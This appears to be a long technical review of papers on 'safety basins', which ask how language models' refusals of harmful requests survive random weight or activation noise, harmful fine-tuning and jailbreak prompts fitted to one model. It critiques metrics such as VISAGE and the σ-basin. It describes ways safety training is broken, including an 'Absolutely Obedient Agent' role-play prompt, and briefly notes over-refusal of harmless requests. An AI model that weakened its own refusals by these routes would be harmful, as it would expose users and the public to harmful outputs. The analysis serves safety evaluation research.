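| α | Lead of "I" over "Sure" (m) | Probability of "I" | Result with greedy decoding | Chance of complying with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 97% | Refuses | 3% |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 92% | Refuses | 8% |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 82% | Refuses | 18% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 62% | Refuses | 38% |
| 0.20 | −0.5 | 38% | Complies | 62% |
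| 0.25 | −1.5 | 18% | Complies | 82% |

As α grows, the lead of "I" over "Sure" shrinks at a constant rate, but the verdict under greedy decoding doesn't change until "Sure" overtakes "I". The curve for this request is therefore flat up to α = 0.15 and then jumps. With random sampling, the same model's curve would slope and have no basin.

A full test combines 80 such requests, and the combined curve is steeper when their leads are more similar. If "Sure" overtakes "I" between α = 0.15 and 0.20 on every request, the ASR rises from 0% to 100% in one step. If the overtaking points are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.45, ten more requests fail at each step and the ASR rises by 12.5 points. Thresholding can therefore explain the flat floor of a basin, but a steep wall also requires most requests to fail at about the same distance. This is plausible for refusals, because a model tends to open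 all of them with the same few words.

The example also shows that models in the same basin can differ in safety. The greedy ASR is 0% at both α = 0 and α = 0.15, but the second model is close to complying and would often do so under random sampling. Experiments are needed to determine whether real basins become slopes under random sampling. Fraser and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama models were less safe on average with random sampling than with greedy decoding, while the Mistral models showed no clear effect, but they did not test randomly perturbed models. Recording the refusal token's lead at each α would show how fast it shrinks, and the model already computes the necessary scores.

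### Whether other abilities have basins

Peng and colleagues argue that the basin is unique to safety. They perturbed Llama-2-7b-Chat along one random direction and tested it on the abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. Refusals had collapsed suddenly, but these scores changed gradually and differently in each subject. The algebra score peaked at α = 0.2, and the foreign policy score was slightly higher at 0.15 than at 0.

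Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model of about the same size on general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench), scoring each generated answer as 1 or 0. All four abilities had basins. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score stayed at exactly 1 up to σ = 0.001, while its scores in mathematics (0.84) and general knowledge (0.76) stayed constant up to σ = 0.0015. On this measure, safety was if anything the first of the three to change. The coding score stayed between 0.86 and 0.89 up to σ = 0.0015, then gradually fell to zero.

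Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. They say Peng and colleagues used benchmarks that measure likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the right answer, and that likelihood changes smoothly as the weights change. When Chen and colleagues applied a likelihood-based benchmark to Qwen2.5-7B, the basin disappeared and the curve was smooth. This is good evidence that scoring can create or remove a basin in a single model.

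Scoring is a less certain explanation for the MMLU results. Testers commonly score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters and marking a question correct if the right letter has the highest, so each result is still pass or fail even though the method uses likelihoods. If Peng and colleagues scored MMLU this way, their curves were thresholded too, and the gradual decline needs another explanation. One possibility is that the top letter's lead over the next varies widely between questions, so that some answers flip after a small perturbation and others only after a large one. Some answers would flip from wrong to right, which could produce the small peaks away from α = 0. Guessing also scores about 25% on four-option questions, which leaves less room for a visible collapse than in a refusal test. The two papers also use different models and scale the noise differently,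 so a fair comparison would test one model along one direction with both kinds of scoring.

Even so, the claim that basins are unique to safety looks too strong. It rests on three subjects in one model, along one direction. Chen and colleagues found basins for several abilities in three families of models.

Chen and colleagues also argue that thresholding is not the whole explanation. If a basin were only a region where the noise is too weak to change the most probable token, greedy decoding would produce the same text throughout. To test this, they asked Qwen2.5-7B for a strategy for hacking into a government database, then put the same request to nine perturbed copies. All the copies refused, but their wording varied. One declined to help "with that request", and another offered advice on cybersecurity instead. The noise had changed some tokens without changing the outcome, which they call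 semantic stability.

This rules out the simplest version of the thresholding account, but not a slightly more careful one. Every printed refusal opens with "I'm sorry, but", which is enough for a keyword check to count it as a refusal. The noise may never have overcome the large leads of these opening tokens, while changing later tokens that had small leads. The example also covers only one prompt, and its stated noise level, σ = 0.01, is puzzlingly far above the 0.006 at which the same model's coding score reaches zero.

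Their mathematics result is harder to explain by the lead of a few opening tokens, because a GSM8K solution usually takes several steps and one wrong number can spoil the final answer. A constant score could mean that small noise changed hardly any tokens, or that the model reached the same answers in different words. Counting the solutions that changed in wording but stayed correct at each noise level would distinguish these possibilities much better than examining one refused request.

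## Turning the curve into a score

Peng and colleagues reduce the safety curve to a single number so that they can rank models by it. They call the number VISAGE, for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". It is an average of the safety margin, which is the gap between a perturbed model's ASR and the worst possible ASR:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], where α ~ U(−0.5, 0.5) and S < S_max

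S(α) is the ASR at distance α along a random direction, the same quantity as f(α) in the earlier formulas. S_max is the worst possible result, which is 100 for ASR. A model that refuses everything therefore has a margin of 100, and one that refuses nothing has a margin of 0. α ~ U(−0.5, 0.5) means that every distance between −0.5 and 0.5 counts equally, and E[…] is the average. Peng and colleagues approximate this average with the 20 steps of the curve, repeat the calculation along three random directions and take the mean. A higher score is meant to indicate a safer model.

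### Which points count

The condition S < S_max may just mean that ASR cannot go above 100, in which case every point on the curve counts. It may instead mean that every point where the ASR has reached 100 should be dropped. The two readings can give very different scores, as an invented curve with 11 points shows.

| α | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
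| ASR (%) | 100 | 100 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 70 | 100 |
| Margin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 0 |

The margins add up to 660. Dividing by 11 gives an all-points average of 60. Dropping the three fully broken points and dividing by 8 gives a trimmed average of 82.5.

The paper's wording supports both versions. Peng and colleagues define VISAGE as the average margin "of all models we have sampled", which suggests the all-points average. The word "volumetric" also suggests this, because that average is proportional to the area between the curve and the 100% line. But under that reading, the condition in the formula would be redundant. They also describe the score as "an average depth within the safety basin", which fits the trimmed average better. In the README file released with their code, they explain that one command plots the landscape and computes the score,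 but they don't give the formula.

The published scores are better evidence of which average was used. Llama-2-7b-Chat's language broke down beyond about |α| = 0.4, and keyword matching generally counts gibberish as a successful attack. Suppose the ASR is 100% everywhere beyond that distance. On a line from −0.5 to 0.5, this region is a fifth of the range, so the all-points average cannot exceed 80. On a two-dimensional surface with the same limits, it is about half the area (1 − π × 0.4² ≈ 0.50), so the all-points average cannot exceed about 50. Peng and colleagues report 85.32 for the line and 73.26 for the surface. Both exceed these limits, so they must be trimmed averages unless the broken models produced many refusal phrases by accident.

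### Depth without width

If VISAGE is a trimmed average, it measures how safe the model is at the points where it is not yet fully broken, and depends very little on how far those points extend. The table compares the curve above with three other invented curves, each with 11 points. Width here means the range of α over which the ASR is at most 5%.

| Curve | All-points average | Trimmed average | Width |
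|---|---|---|---|
| The curve above | 60 | 82.5 | 0.5 |
| Narrow: ASR 0% from −0.1 to 0.1, 100% elsewhere | 27.3 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Wide: ASR 0% from −0.4 to 0.4, 100% elsewhere | 81.8 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Leaky: ASR 17.5% at every point | 82.5 | 82.5 | none |

The narrow and wide basins both have a perfect trimmed average, although the wide basin is four times as wide. The narrow basin even scores higher than the curve above, which stays safe over a range two and a half times as long. This is because the narrow basin's ASR jumps straight from 0% to 100%, with no intermediate values to lower the average.

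Width does have some effect on the trimmed average when the walls slope, because a wider safe floor gives the wall points less weight. With three floor points at 0% and one point on each wall, one at 60% and the other at 70%, the trimmed average is 74. With seven floor points and the same walls, it is 85.6. The all-points average rises much more, from 33.6 to 70.

Two quite different basins can have the same score. The model with the leaky curve complies with 14 of the 80 harmful requests before any perturbation, while the model in the first row refuses all of them, yet both have a trimmed average of 82.5. Switching to the all-points average wouldn't solve this, because the leaky model would then have the highest score in the table.

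An average also ignores the order of the points. If the 11 values were rearranged so that the ASR was highest at α = 0 and lowest near the edges, both averages would stay the same, but the curve would be a hill instead of a basin. A real model can also be less safe at its center, as Peng and colleagues found when they tested Vicuna without its system prompt. It was less safe at its released weights than at some nearby points.

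The trimmed average can also drop when a slight improvement in ASR brings a point past the cut-off. Suppose that at one of the three broken points in the first curve, one gibberish response happens to contain a phrase on the refusal list. The ASR there falls from 100% to 98.75%, so the point now counts, with a margin of 1.25. The trimmed average drops from 82.5 to 73.5, while the all-points average rises only from 60 to 60.1.

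With more points and three directions, one such accident matters less. If a curve has 14 points below 100% with an average margin of 82.5, adding a fifteenth with a margin of 1.25 lowers that curve's score by 5.4 and the mean of three curves by 1.8. Two such accidents on different curves would lower the mean by 3.6, more than the gap of 3.3 between the second and third models in Peng and colleagues' main ranking. A comparison between models should therefore report both averages, or at least how many points the trimming removed.

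### Measuring width and smoothness

Peng and colleagues name width and smoothness as measures for future work. They found that Llama-2-13b-Chat has a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version, and they suggest a wide basin as a possible goal for training. A measure of width would be useful because VISAGE could give almost the same score to two models whose basins differ in this way.

To measure width, the tester has to decide how much loss of safety is acceptable. In the first invented curve, a limit of 5% gives a basin from −0.2 to 0.3, while a limit of 0% gives one from −0.1 to 0.2. The distance to the nearer edge is more useful than the total width, which doesn't show whether the basin is lopsided. With the 5% limit, a model that drifts in the negative direction can move only 0.2 before it leaves the basin, which is less than half the total width.

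A few extra tests can locate an edge more precisely. Suppose the ASR is acceptable at α = 0.20 and unacceptable at α = 0.25. Testing the midpoint shows which half of the gap contains the edge, and the tester can then halve the remaining gap again. Three tests narrow it from 0.05 to about 0.006 and, at 80 requests each, require 240 answers. This assumes that the ASR crosses the limit only once in the gap.

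Smoothness could mean gently sloping walls or an absence of bumps. A simple way to measure bumps is to add up the absolute changes in ASR between neighboring points. Any curve that starts at 100%, reaches 0% and returns to 100% has a total of at least 200 percentage points, and the first invented curve has exactly 200. A spike from 0% to 50% and back in the middle of the floor would add another 100. It would also lower the trimmed average, but that score alone would not show whether a spike or a gradual slope was responsible.

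### How many directions, and at what cost

A score based on random directions can vary with the directions drawn, so researchers need to check by how much. Peng and colleagues computed curves for Llama-2-7b-Chat along eight random directions, and the average had settled by the eighth. They judged the average of three directions "close enough" to the average of eight and used three from then on.

This check covers one model, and without the eight separate scores it is hard to tell how large a difference between models would be meaningful. If scores from single directions had a standard deviation of 5 points, the mean of three would have a standard error of 5/√3 ≈ 2.9, and the difference between two models' means would have a standard error of about 4.1. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard errors would be 1.2 and 1.6. Publishing the score for each direction would let readers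 make this calculation and would require no new experiments.

Peng and colleagues also computed VISAGE on two-dimensional surfaces and found that four models kept the same order. Peng and colleagues therefore use lines, which require far fewer answers. Three lines at 1,600 answers each require 4,800, against 32,000 for a single surface. The surface scores were about 12 or 13 points lower, so scores from lines and surfaces are not comparable. The surface has more points far from the centre. The average distance from the centre is 0.25 on the line and about 0.38 on the square, whose corners are 0.71 away.

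The released code needs about 27 GB of memory on one A100, a graphics processor common in data centres, to compute a direction for Llama-2-7b-Chat. That is close to the combined size of the model's weights and the direction, each of which consists of seven billion numbers at two bytes each.

VISAGE most clearly saves work for a tester who would otherwise fine-tune the model on many datasets. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10 to 100 harmful examples, for five passes through the data, and tested the results on up to 520 requests. VISAGE requires about nine times as many answers as one of those full tests, but it avoids training, for which they used four A100s, and the tester doesn't have to choose any fine-tuning data. For a developer worried about one particular dataset, fine-tuning a copy of the model on it may take less work, and it tests that dataset's effect directly.

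### The σ-basin as a measure of width

One can instead fix the acceptable drop in score and measure how much noise a model can withstand before exceeding it. The basin paper discussed above, originally titled *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), does this with the σ-basin, where the tolerance τ sets the acceptable drop. Suppose a model scores 1.00 without noise, 0.93 on average at σ = 0.003 and 0.86 at σ = 0.004. With τ = 0.1, it has a σ-basin at 0.003 but not at 0.004. The largest σ that passes measures the basin's width.

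This measure has the opposite weakness to VISAGE's. It compares a model only with its own starting score, so the leaky model above, which complies with 17.5% of requests at every point, would pass easily. Interpreting a σ-basin therefore also requires the model's original safety score.

Averaging over the noise can also hide rare failures. A mean score of 0.90 could mean that every noisy copy scores 0.90, or that 90% of the copies are perfectly safe and 10% have lost every refusal. Chen and colleagues therefore also use a strict definition, based on the share of random directions along which the score does not fall at all.

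### Putting a lower bound on the share of directions

Nobody can test every direction, but a sample can support a statement such as "at least this share of directions keeps the score". Chen and colleagues obtain this kind of lower bound with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on an unknown proportion. The tester draws n random directions and counts the number x that keep the score. The method then finds the share p at which x or more successes would be just barely believable:

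P(x or more successes in n directions, if the true share is p) = γ/2

Here γ is the accepted chance of error. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.01 for 99% confidence, and divide it by two because the method also produces an upper bound. If every direction succeeds, the probability on the left is pⁿ, and the lower bound is

p = (0.005)^(1/n)

For three directions without a failure, this is the cube root of 0.005, or about 0.171. If only 17.1% of all directions kept the score, three random ones would all keep it with probability 0.171³ ≈ 0.005, right at the limit. At this level of confidence, three successes therefore support only the claim that more than 17% of directions keep the score.

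| Directions tested, with no failures | Lower bound on the share that keeps the score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17.1% |
| 8 | 51.6% |
| 20 | 76.7% |
| 51 | 90.1% |
| 528 | 99.0% |

A claim of "more than 90%" thus takes about 51 directions without a failure. If one direction fails, it takes 72.

Three directions may still be enough for VISAGE despite these figures, because VISAGE is a mean score rather than a share of directions. The Clopper-Pearson method uses only whether each direction passed or failed, while the precision of a mean depends on how much the scores vary. If single-direction scores differ by only a point or two, three of them can estimate the mean quite well. Chen and colleagues found nearly identical curves along different random directions, which suggests that scores may often be this close.

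A stable mean can still miss a minority of bad directions. If 90% of directions give a VISAGE of 85 and the other 10% give 40, the true mean is 80.5. But three random directions will all come from the majority 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), and the tester would then see three scores of 85 and no sign of the lower ones. Testing 51 random directions would miss the minority less than 0.5% of the time.

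The bound also applies only to random directions, not to the directions that fine-tuning follows. For fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues derive a separate guarantee from the σ-basin, which depends on the mean score rather than the share of directions.

### What the test shows for Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues used a sample size of 100,000 for both definitions. For the mean score, each trial is one answer, counted as safe or unsafe. If the trials are independent and the mean is near 0.9, the 99% interval extends only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. But independence requires fresh noise for each answer, because answers from the same perturbed copy tend to be safe or unsafe together. If a tester took 100 answers from each of 1,000 copies, the real uncertainty could be much larger than the formula gives.

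Under the strict definition, each trial is a whole direction. Testing 100,000 directions on even 80 requests each at a single noise level would produce eight million answers, more than 1,600 times as many as VISAGE requires. Sampling a few hundred directions would be enough for most practical claims.

On the safety benchmark, Chen and colleagues report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions form strict basins at σ = 0.01, and more than 65% at σ = 0.02. These results conflict with the raw scores, in which safety stays at exactly 1 only up to σ = 0.001. The table shows both this conflict and the one already noted for the mean score.

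| Finding for Qwen2.5-7B | σ in the raw scores or main example | σ in the account of the statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score does not fall at all | up to 0.001 | 0.01, for more than 90% of directions |
| Mean safety score of at least 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

The values in the last column are ten times those in the middle one, which a misplaced decimal point in the account of the test would explain. Such an error would also explain why the settings for the strict definition cover noise only up to 0.003, while the results for that definition refer to 0.01 and 0.02. The paper doesn't confirm this, but the smaller values are safer to use because they fit better with the same model's coding scores. Testing ten noisy copies at σ = 0.001 and ten at σ = 0.01, with 80 requests each, would take only 1,600 answers and should show which scale is right.

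## What random perturbation shows about aligned models

Chat models from several developers keep refusing harmful requests after small random changes to their weights, but stop refusing fairly abruptly when the changes get larger. Peng and colleagues first noticed that the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed near the chat model when they moved the weights in a straight line from the pretrained Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7b-Chat.

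Random perturbations were applied to the weights of four aligned models: Llama-2-7b-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. All four had a safety basin with steep walls, though the basins differed in depth and width.

### Four models that look alike at their released weights

The table compares the VISAGE scores with the results of an ordinary safety test on all 520 AdvBench requests.

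| Model | Requests not refused, out of 520 | ASR | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2 | 0.38% | 90.40 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 1 | 0.19% | 85.32 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 6 | 1.15% | 82.04 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 13 | 2.5% | 77.37 or 73.26 |

All four models look safe on the ordinary test, where even Vicuna refused 97.5% of the requests. Their VISAGE scores span at least 13 points, but the ranking is nearly the same as by ASR. The only difference is which Llama model ranks as safer, and the ASRs of those two models differ by a single answer.

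Some of the spread may also come from differences between the released models before any perturbation. Vicuna had an ASR of 5% on the 80 requests used for the landscapes. Llama-2-7b-Chat failed at most one of them, because it failed only one of the full 520. If Vicuna kept failing 5% of requests across the whole floor of its basin, this would lower its score by up to 5 points, more than half of the 8-point gap between its 77.37 and Llama-2-7b-Chat's 85.32.

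Peng and colleagues give two scores for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 without explaining the difference, though the model ranks last with either. The lower score, 73.26, is identical to their score for Llama-2-7b-Chat's two-dimensional surface, so it may be a copying error. If it is a second measurement along new random directions, repeated measurements of one model can differ by 4.1 points. Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral are only 3.3 points apart, so their order would be uncertain.

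A high score can also reflect excessive caution. Peng and colleagues point out that Llama 2 tends to be conservative and may refuse harmless requests too. VISAGE does not penalize this, so a model that refused every request would score very well.

### The effect of the system prompt

Llama-3-8B-Instruct came without a default system prompt, so Peng and colleagues gave it Llama 2's for the ranking above. They also measured six models with several system prompts to see how much of the basin depends on the prompt. The role-play prompt tells the model it is now an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", the same persona that Qi and colleagues used in their identity-shifting data. The optimized prompts are safety instructions that other researchers had automatically tuned for a particular model, and were available only for the two Mistral models.

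| VISAGE with each system prompt | None | Default | Llama 2's | Optimized | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 80.68 | 85.32 | 85.32 | – | 86.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.10 | – | 90.40 | – | 78.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 20.78 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 86.24 | 52.65 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 64.90 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.53 | 75.54 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 56.13 | 82.03 | 80.18 | – | 77.13 |
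| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.56 | 77.37 | 81.62 | – | 81.61 |

Removing the default prompt lowered the score of every model that had one. The drop was 4 or 5 points for Llama-2-7b-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, but 53 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. A few sentences therefore accounted for most of Mistral's score. Since VISAGE averages over perturbed copies, those sentences must have protected many of the copies as well as the original.

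Llama 2's prompt raised all six safety scores, by between 4.6 and 64.9 points, compared with no prompt. Compared with the default prompts, it lowered two of them. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 fell from 82.04 to 73.69, and Vicuna-7B-v1.3 from 82.03 to 80.18. The Vicuna drop is small enough to be chance, because each score is a mean over only three random directions, but the Mistral drop of more than 8 points is harder to dismiss. Peng and colleagues conclude that the prompt "universally enhances safety across models", which is true compared with no prompt but not compared with the default prompts, the baseline they name.

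Their similar claim about optimized safety prompts has the same problem. The optimized prompt raised the older Mistral model's score by 12 points but lowered the newer one's by 6.5.

The ranking of the four main models also changes when they all get the same prompt. With no prompt or with Llama 2's prompt, the order is Llama 3, Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. With the role-play prompt, Llama 3 drops to third. Mistral ranks ahead of Vicuna only when each model has its own default prompt. Mistral's default includes an instruction to avoid harmful and unethical content, while Vicuna's only calls for helpful, detailed and polite answers.

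The published ranking therefore compares each model together with its default prompt, which makes sense for someone who will deploy it that way. But anyone who downloads the weights can delete the prompt, so the scores without one seem more relevant to the risk from strangers fine-tuning the model.

Two results in the table look odd. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored almost exactly the same with the role-play prompt, which requires total obedience, as with the safety prompt optimized for it. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 81.61 with the role-play prompt and 81.62 with Llama 2's safety instructions. The prompts may be equally protective for these models, but the similar scores could also be due to the way VISAGE treats broken models.

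If VISAGE is a trimmed average, as the published scores suggest, a protective prompt can lower the score. This happens when the prompt makes a badly damaged model produce a few refusal phrases, which adds a point with a tiny margin that the average would otherwise leave out. Mistral's score could have fallen because Llama 2's prompt made the model less safe near its released weights, or because it made the model slightly safer far from them. Averaging every point would help to distinguish these explanations and could be done with the existing answers.

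### Prompts built for one exact set of weights

The results so far concern direct requests. Some jailbreak prompts are instead found by searching for wording that defeats one particular model, and these often fail on slightly perturbed copies of that model. Peng and colleagues tested such prompts from *JailbreakBench* and found that some perturbed versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 were considerably safer than the originals.

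Only six prompts were available for the Llama test. Four of them worked on the released model in this experiment, for an ASR of 66.67%. One more or one fewer success would change the ASR by almost 17 percentage points.

There is also a selection effect. The six prompts were in the collection because they had succeeded against the released weights, so they would probably do worse on almost any other model, even if the released weights were not unusually vulnerable. The result is still a useful warning about the word "basin", because a landscape drawn with fitted prompts can have a high ASR at its centre and lower values nearby.

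Peng and colleagues suggest perturbing the weights before generating an answer as a simple defence. They add that attackers could respond by designing prompts that work on both the original model and several perturbed copies.

### Basins in other model families

Chen and colleagues found safety basins in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model. The descriptive claim is much more secure than it would be from one paper, because a different group got a similar result with a different kind of noise and mostly different models.

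The plots rescale each ability's curve so that its best value becomes 0 and its worst becomes 1. Readers can therefore compare the widths of different abilities' basins, but not their depths. In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, while the coding basin was narrower. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin.

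Whether the two widths are about equal depends on how much change one allows. In Qwen2.5-7B's raw scores, safety began to change at a slightly lower noise level than general knowledge did. The difference is larger in the Mistral model, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this model may lose its safety more easily during fine-tuning. They did not test this, since their safety experiments with fine-tuning used Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral also did poorly in the VISAGE comparison whenever all the models had the same prompt, but that was an older Mistral model, so the two results support each other only weakly.

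Basins also appear in models that accept images. Chen and colleagues perturbed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and InternVL2.5-8B, and tested them on reading text in pictures, interpreting charts, answering specialist questions about images, and refusing requests related to hate speech. In all three models, the basin was widest for reading text and narrower for safety and the harder visual tasks. Chen and colleagues assume that later training adds these abilities on top of basic perception and leaves them more fragile. This assumption fits these results, but it doesn't explain why safety was as robust as general knowledge in the text-only Llama and Qwen models.

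*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) included a two-dimensional safety landscape in its analysis of models that had already undergone harmful training. This kind of diagnosis doesn't need VISAGE or any other score to predict fine-tuning damage, because the damage is already known.

### Larger models have wider basins

Both groups found that larger models have wider basins. Peng and colleagues published the curves for the two sizes of Llama 2's chat model but did not report how much the basins differ in width.

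Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models. In the smallest, with half a billion weights, performance declined smoothly with no clear basin, so not every aligned language model has one. The basins became larger and clearer as the models grew, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. This pattern held for safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

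"Twice as wide" refers to σ, the noise added to each weight. The difference in total distance moved is larger, because the length of the noise is σ√n and the larger model has more weights. The square root of 32/7 is about 2.1, so doubling σ as well makes the distance roughly four times as long. The two groups scaled their noise differently and found the same trend, so the trend is less likely to come from the choice of units.

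One plausible explanation is that larger models are more confident. If a larger model gives its top token a bigger lead over the alternatives, noise has to be stronger to change the token. Chen and colleagues also link flatness to confidence. They report that basins tend to be wider for easier tasks than for harder ones and that they widen gradually during pretraining, and both findings fit this explanation. Measuring the leads directly in models of different sizes would be a good test.

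Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning and jailbreaks. They infer this from their theory of basin size and did not fine-tune the six models to check it. Their largest model is small by current standards. None of the models in these comparisons uses a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Noise might affect such models differently, because a small change could send a token through different weights.

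### Noise in the activations

Adding random noise to a model's activations instead of its weights can make refusals fail quite often. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to the activations at every layer while the models answered harmful requests. They used Llama Guard 2 to label the answers and ran 12 trials at each noise level. The table gives the highest average rate of unsafe answers for each of seven models.

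| Model | Unsafe answers without noise | Highest average with noise | σ of that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 5% | 31.4% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 6% | 26.1% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2 27B IT | 2% | 15.8% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 2% | 32% | 0.0075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 1% | 31.3% | 0.0095 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 12% | 26.3% | 0.00325 |
| Yi 1.5 6B Chat | 30% | 35.2% | 0.009 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest increase as 27%, but the detailed results include increases of about 30 percentage points for both Llama models. Shahani and Scheutz conclude that safety training is brittle. For several reasons, this finding is compatible with the existence of a safety basin, although the two seem to contradict each other.

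The choice of noise levels matters most. Shahani and Scheutz ran short trials to find levels that clearly changed the results but left the text readable, then measured each model within that range. Their experiment therefore focuses on the region where refusals begin to fail and mostly leaves out any flat region before it. Even so, part of a flat region seems to be visible in the results for Llama-3.1 8B. Its rate of unsafe answers was 1.0% without noise and 1.8% at σ = 0.0070, then rose to 4.9%, 8.8%, 13.5%, 21.6% and 31.3% as σ increased in steps of 0.0005. The rate barely changed until about three quarters of the maximum noise and then climbed, which is consistent with a basin.

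The values of σ also aren't comparable, because one kind of noise goes into activations and the other into weights.

The effect of weight noise also depends on how often it is drawn. A tester draws it only once, but Shahani and Scheutz drew new noise every time the model computed its next token, which gives a refusal many separate chances to fail. Suppose that fresh noise has a 5% chance of breaking a refusal at each of its first five tokens. The refusal then has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of surviving all five, so about 23% of refusals would fail. A single change to the weights, by contrast, might leave all five tokens intact on most requests.

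Resilience to activation noise did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Gemma 7B was less resilient than Gemma 2B, but Gemma-2 27B withstood far stronger noise than either. However, Shahani and Scheutz did not scale the noise to the typical size of each model's activations. The noise level for Gemma-2 27B was over 100 times that for Llama-3 8B, and much of this difference could come from the size of the two models' activations. These results are therefore weak evidence against the trend that both weight-space papers found.

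Shahani and Scheutz also claim that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, but the experiment behind this claim didn't involve safety training. They fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B on school mathematics problems, varying the number of different examples and the number of passes through the data. Under strong noise, the versions had similar mathematics scores. Refusals might behave the same way, but testing that would require repeating the experiment with safety data.

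Qwen2.5 7B was an exception to the general pattern. As activation noise increased, it went from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no answer, without giving readable harmful answers in between. This agrees with the weight-space result that its safety basin is about as wide as its general-knowledge basin, because in both experiments refusals survived about as much noise as other abilities did. The two experiments don't agree for Llama-3.1 8B. Its basins were also about equally wide under weight noise, but under activation noise it gave many unsafe answers while its text was still readable.

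Qwen2 gave more unsafe answers under noise than Qwen2.5. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5 more robust, because its developers rewarded harmlessness directly during that stage. But the developers also changed the architecture and increased the pretraining data from 7 to 18 trillion tokens, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A better test would be to train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with reinforcement learning for harmlessness and the other with only supervised safety training, and then perturb both.

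## Moving the weights along trained and worst-case directions

With an aligned model and a fine-tuned version of it, researchers can plot safety along the straight line between their weights, from α = 0 at the aligned model to α = 1 at the fine-tuned one. Unlike a random direction, which leads to models that nobody would train, this line has a real model at each end and follows the net change from fine-tuning. The plot shows how much of that change can be applied before the model stops refusing harmful requests, and whether its safety declines gradually or suddenly.

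Such a plot can be made only once the second model exists. It can help explain the damage after fine-tuning, but it can't help predict it beforehand unless different datasets move the weights in similar directions.

### From a pretrained model to a chat model

Peng and colleagues first saw a safety basin when they moved the weights in a straight line from the pretrained Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-7b-Chat. With the chat model's template, measured safety stayed flat near the chat end of the line.

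Moving along the line from the chat model to the pretrained model gradually removes the alignment training. The flat stretch means that the model keeps refusing after losing a small part of that training, although losing all of it restores the pretrained model, which has no safety training.

The blends lie on a straight line between the two ends, but Llama 2's weights followed a different path during training, so the blends are not stages in that training. The plot therefore shows which blends refuse harmful requests, but not when the model learned to refuse them.

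### Following a harmful fine-tuning run

To see how fine-tuning breaks a model's safety, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs (passes through the data). The final model had an ASR of 100% on the 80 AdvBench requests used for the landscapes and 95.4% on all 520. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after every epoch and marked its position on the landscape. The model moved further from its starting point with each epoch and ended outside the safety basin.

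A checkpoint doesn't normally lie exactly on the line between the first and last models, so it has to be projected onto it. The standard formula is

αₖ = (θₖ − θ)ᵀd / ‖d‖²

where θₖ is the checkpoint after epoch k, and d runs from the aligned model θ to the final fine-tuned one. The formula gives the position on the line that is closest to the checkpoint. The starting model always lands at 0 and the final one at 1, so only the four checkpoints in between provide new information.

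Projection discards the distance between the checkpoint and the line. In a two-weight example, let the aligned model be at (0, 0), the final model at (4, 0) and a checkpoint at (2, 3). The checkpoint projects to (2, 0), where α = 0.5, although it is 3 units away from that point. The height of the landscape there is the ASR of the blended model at (2, 0), and the checkpoint itself could be much safer or much less safe.

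The dots on the plot therefore show how far each checkpoint had moved along the line toward the endpoint of training, not how safe it was. Testing the checkpoints directly would take only 80 answers each. Reporting their distances from the line would also help, since a checkpoint far from the line may have little in common with the blend beneath its dot.

Peng and colleagues considered principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions that capture most of the variation between checkpoints. They rejected it because existing software would struggle with a table of several checkpoints by seven billion weights. But with so few checkpoints, PCA can use a much smaller table of the dot products between each pair. For the starting model and five epochs, this table is six by six, so the calculation is feasible. It would show how much of the change in weights during training a single line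 misses.

### Adding safe examples to the harmful ones

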